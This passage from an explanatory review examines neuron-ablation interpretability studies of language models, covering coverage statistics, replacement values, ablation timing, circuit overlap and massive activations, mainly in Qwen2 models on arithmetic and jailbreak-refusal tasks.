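Suppose there are ten prompts. Ablating one neuron flips prompts 1 to 4, ablating a second flips 4 to 7, and ablating a third flips 8 to 10. Coverage is 100%, although no single ablation flips more than four prompts. The coverage figure also doesn't predict what ablating all three neurons together would do.

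Coverage near 100% can come from one strong neuron or from many weak ones. In Qwen2-7B, one neuron in layer 4 spoils nearly every correct sum by itself, so the other 134 agonists hardly affect the total. If 135 neurons each flipped a random 5% of the prompts instead, their combined coverage would still be 99.9%. Sovrano and colleagues do not report the coverage of an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which would be a useful baseline.

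| Model | Sums solved | Agonists | Coverage of correct sums | Coverage of wrong sums |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 100% | 11.7% |

GPT-J gets only 2% of the sums in the dataset right, and 100% coverage means that each of these is broken by at least one agonist. The 11.7% in the last column is the share of wrong sums that are repaired, which is many more prompts, about 11.5% of the dataset. Some of these repairs may be luck, because each wrong answer gets up to 310 chances to change to the right number.

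In Qwen2-7B, the repairs cover about 20% of the dataset, so someone who knew which neuron to ablate for each wrong sum, and when to leave the model alone, could raise its accuracy from 72% to 92%. Ablating all 135 agonists at once would not achieve this, because they include the layer 4 neuron whose ablation ruins nearly every answer. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that better models leave more near misses, which are easier to repair.

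### The value put in the neuron's place

Whether a neuron counts as necessary also depends on what replaces its activation. The main runs use the neuron's mean at each position in the answer. In a second run on arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, Sovrano and colleagues used the observed activation closest to the neuron's overall mean. The rule learner then found rules for 50 agonists, down from 135. Coverage of the correct sums was 100% in both runs, so coverage did not reflect this drop.

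For most neurons, the two replacement values should be close, because some observed activation will lie near the mean. They can differ greatly for a neuron with rare, extreme activations. Suppose a neuron is near 0 on 250 prompts and near 1,000 on six. Its mean is about 23, a value it never takes, while the closest observed value is near 0. Replacing the activation with 23 could disrupt the model's output on all 250 ordinary prompts, even if the neuron normally has no effect on them. This might explain some of the lost agonists, but the second run also stopped using a separate mean for each position. Sovrano and colleagues do not report how many neurons the two lists share.

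In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which removes information the model was using, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing makes later layers treat the prompt as a different one or gives them a combination of values that never occurred in training. To reduce it, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's value on every prompt. No constant carries information about the particular prompt, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing.

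They tested this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task with two names. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 33% as much damage as replacing it with the mean and 11% as much as replacing it with zero. About two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation was therefore spoofing. Single neurons may behave differently, but testing this with ten constants on each of the 135 agonists would take only 1,350 interventions. If a constant left nearly all the answers intact, the model would not need that neuron's information, even though the neuron is an agonist under mean ablation.

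### When the ablation happens

Sovrano and colleagues used 1,024 examples from HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. They located no reliable agonists when they ablated neurons only during the answer, as in the main experiments. When they also ablated neurons while the model read the prompt, they found 29 agonists with rules in Qwen2-7B and 26 in Qwen2-1.5B.

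They conclude that the task depends on processing the input. There may also be a more mechanical reason for the result. In standard text-generation code, the pass over the prompt also produces the first token of the answer. If their code works this way, an ablation that starts after that pass cannot change the first token, which may settle the label in HANS. An arithmetic answer of several digits could still change after its first token.

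An empty list can therefore mean that the ablation came too late. Ablating earlier, while the model reads the question, can also mislead, because a neuron that matters at that stage may help the model understand the question rather than choose an answer.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion even when the other evidence looks good. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected groups of 12 hidden MLP units and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, intervening only at the last token of the prompt and measuring the margin between the right answer and a chosen alternative.

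In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz chose the 12 units largely by how much zeroing them lowered the margin. Zeroing the group lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units barely changed it. The group's effect was nearly the sum of its members' individual effects. The result also held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones, where the margin fell by 24%.

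Yavuz then replaced the same units' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly moved. Replacing them with their mean over other questions made no difference either. The activations were almost constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model relied on, but there was no sign that this signal carried information about any particular capital.

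CHA's main runs replace a neuron's activation with its mean, so a steady unit like these would not qualify as an agonist. This keeps one kind of misleading result off the list, but it also narrows what necessity means. A neuron that marks the task as arithmetic, with equal activation on every sum, could be essential, yet replacing its activation with the mean over arithmetic prompts would have no effect.

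The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The right answer is Scar, but the model must first identify Simba. Yavuz patched 12 units with their activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the right one on 28 of 32 questions, while patching random units never did.

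The full group was rarely needed. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four units in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. A single unit was enough on only eight of the 28 questions. On the other 20, testing these 12 units one at a time would have found none that changed the answer, although two to eight of them together could change it.

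On 17 of the 28 questions, at least two subsets with no units in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the margin was small, happening on 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. It seems plausible, since many different small changes can reverse a close decision.

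Patching these groups had much less effect on other questions. But when Yavuz patched them with activations from a different two-step question, the median question's margin still fell by 85–92%. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate answer.

### Different lists, same computation

Exhaustive ablation tests every neuron, so there is only one correct list of agonists for a given set of prompts, replacement value and threshold. That list may not be the only explanation of the behaviour, because a search on different prompts may return different neurons even if the model does the same thing on both sets.

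Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but the connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. The circuits were made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in five Pythia models, which had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each extraction three times, which gave 75 circuits. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

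As a check, they trained small models on a task that required two different rules, and the same tests did detect the difference. The lesson for CHA is to test each list on the other's prompts before concluding that two lists represent two mechanisms.

### Does a neuron serve one behaviour?

Sovrano and colleagues got some evidence on specificity from a control with deliberately bad rules. They shuffled the success labels before learning the rules, so the slices no longer reflected what the model got right. They then searched for agonists and tried to learn a rule for each, as usual. The table combines results from three models on arithmetic and jailbreaking. A rule counts as good if it scores at least 0.7 out of 1 on held-out prompts.

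| How the team chose the slices | Agonists with a rule | Good rules | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned rules | 1,486 | 399 | 27% |
| Clusters of similar internal states, no rule | 1,211 | 342 | 28% |
| Learned rules, random test prompts | 1,170 | 258 | 22% |
| Rules from shuffled labels | 242 | 124 | 51% |

Slices based on learned rules led to more than three times as many good rules as slices based on shuffled ones, so the choice of slices affects what the search finds. But this advantage came entirely from finding more agonists that had rules. Among those agonists, the ones found with shuffled labels were almost twice as likely to have a good rule. Slices made without any rule led to nearly as many good rules as the learned ones. The control therefore does not show that an agonist serves the rule that led the search to it.

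The shares for learned rules look better when the team fits and scores the rules on all eligible prompts, reaching 90% compared with 72% for shuffled labels. But scoring a rule on the prompts used to fit it only measures how well it describes those flips, and doesn't test whether it predicts new ones. Even a rule that predicts well may reflect the prompts more than the neuron. For example, if sums with large results are fragile, many unrelated ablations will break them, and the rule "large result" will predict the flips for all of those ablations.

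The overlap between tasks is more direct evidence. In Qwen2-7B, only 9 neurons were on both the list of 135 arithmetic agonists and the list of 120 jailbreaking agonists, so most agonists seem to be specific to one of the two tasks. Still, two random lists of these lengths would share about 0.16 neurons on average, so the overlap is more than 50 times what chance would produce. The count of 9 may also be too low, because both searches missed some agonists and a neuron with a strength of 0.19 on the second task would not count as shared. Testing the 135 arithmetic agonists directly on the second task would take only 135 interventions per regime.

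Other work supports the idea that small parts of a model can be specific to a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. For each task, they used two attribution methods to find a circuit and measured how much accuracy fell when they zeroed it. They then subtracted the average fall caused by zeroing the other tasks' circuits. For circuits of hidden MLP units, the difference was 29.4 percentage points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with the other method. For circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it was 0.7 and 5.4 points, respectively.

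The hidden units were specific to a task but varied across its examples. With EAP-IG, units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9% of the circuit for a single example. An output coordinate could be less specific than a hidden unit because every hidden unit in the layer can contribute to it.

### Early layers and general damage

Of the 50 neurons whose ablation most damages arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, 42 are in layers 3 and 4. They might hold information about the numbers, or they could be channels that the whole model relies on, so that ablating them disrupts any output.

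Researchers have found such channels in other models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few entries of the residual stream that suddenly become enormous in an early layer and stay nearly constant until close to the end. They appear in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces those in LLaMA2-7B to unusually large weights in an early MLP. The outliers occur in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, and strongly affect which tokens later layers attend to.

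The Qwen family also has very large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. One such value can affect every other coordinate, because each layer rescales the stream by its overall size before using it. If one of 1,536 entries is 8,000 and the rest are about 1, removing the large one makes the others about 200 times larger after rescaling.

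Outliers also seem to be useful to the models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that ablating them significantly lowers performance on other tasks. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), researchers gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outlier reappeared inside that channel.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* shows that zeroing a few neurons can damage a wide range of abilities. Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons made each of 21 models collapse. Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which ranged from coding to factual questions. Most of the zeroed neurons were in the part of the MLP that writes to the residual stream, and they clustered in the first and last layers.

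But zeroing those neurons does severe damage only when they are all zeroed together, as in other cases of self-repair. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million. Zeroing any three raised it to at most 25, and zeroing any one raised it to at most 18.5. Ablating any one of CHA's strongest agonists is enough to break arithmetic, so they are not simply the same phenomenon as these critical neurons.

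There are two more reasons to doubt that the early agonists are ordinary massive activations. CHA's arithmetic ablations leave the prompt untouched, including the first token, where the largest values tend to occur. They also replace activations with the mean, which barely changes a value that is nearly constant.

The small overlap between tasks is stronger evidence against general damage. In the jailbreaking task, nonsense counts as a safe response, so a neuron whose ablation disrupts all output should be an agonist there too. But at least 33 of the 42 early neurons are not on both lists. The search is unlikely to have missed that many strong agonists, because its recall for them is high in the positive regime.

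A neuron could also be necessary for writing numbers of any kind without helping to calculate them. It would then look specific to calculation when compared against a task whose answers are mostly words. Asking the model to copy a number would help to distinguish the two roles. The type of wrong answer is also useful evidence, since a plausible number suggests a problem with the calculation, while a string of symbols suggests broader damage.

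Researchers could also check whether the same coordinate numbers recur in layers 3 and 4, because both layers write to the same residual stream. Recurrence would suggest a shared channel but wouldn't show what that channel carries. The most direct test is to ablate each of the 135 agonists on unrelated tasks. Ten tasks would take 1,350 interventions, about two-thirds as many as CHA used to search Qwen2-7B under one arithmetic rule in the positive regime.
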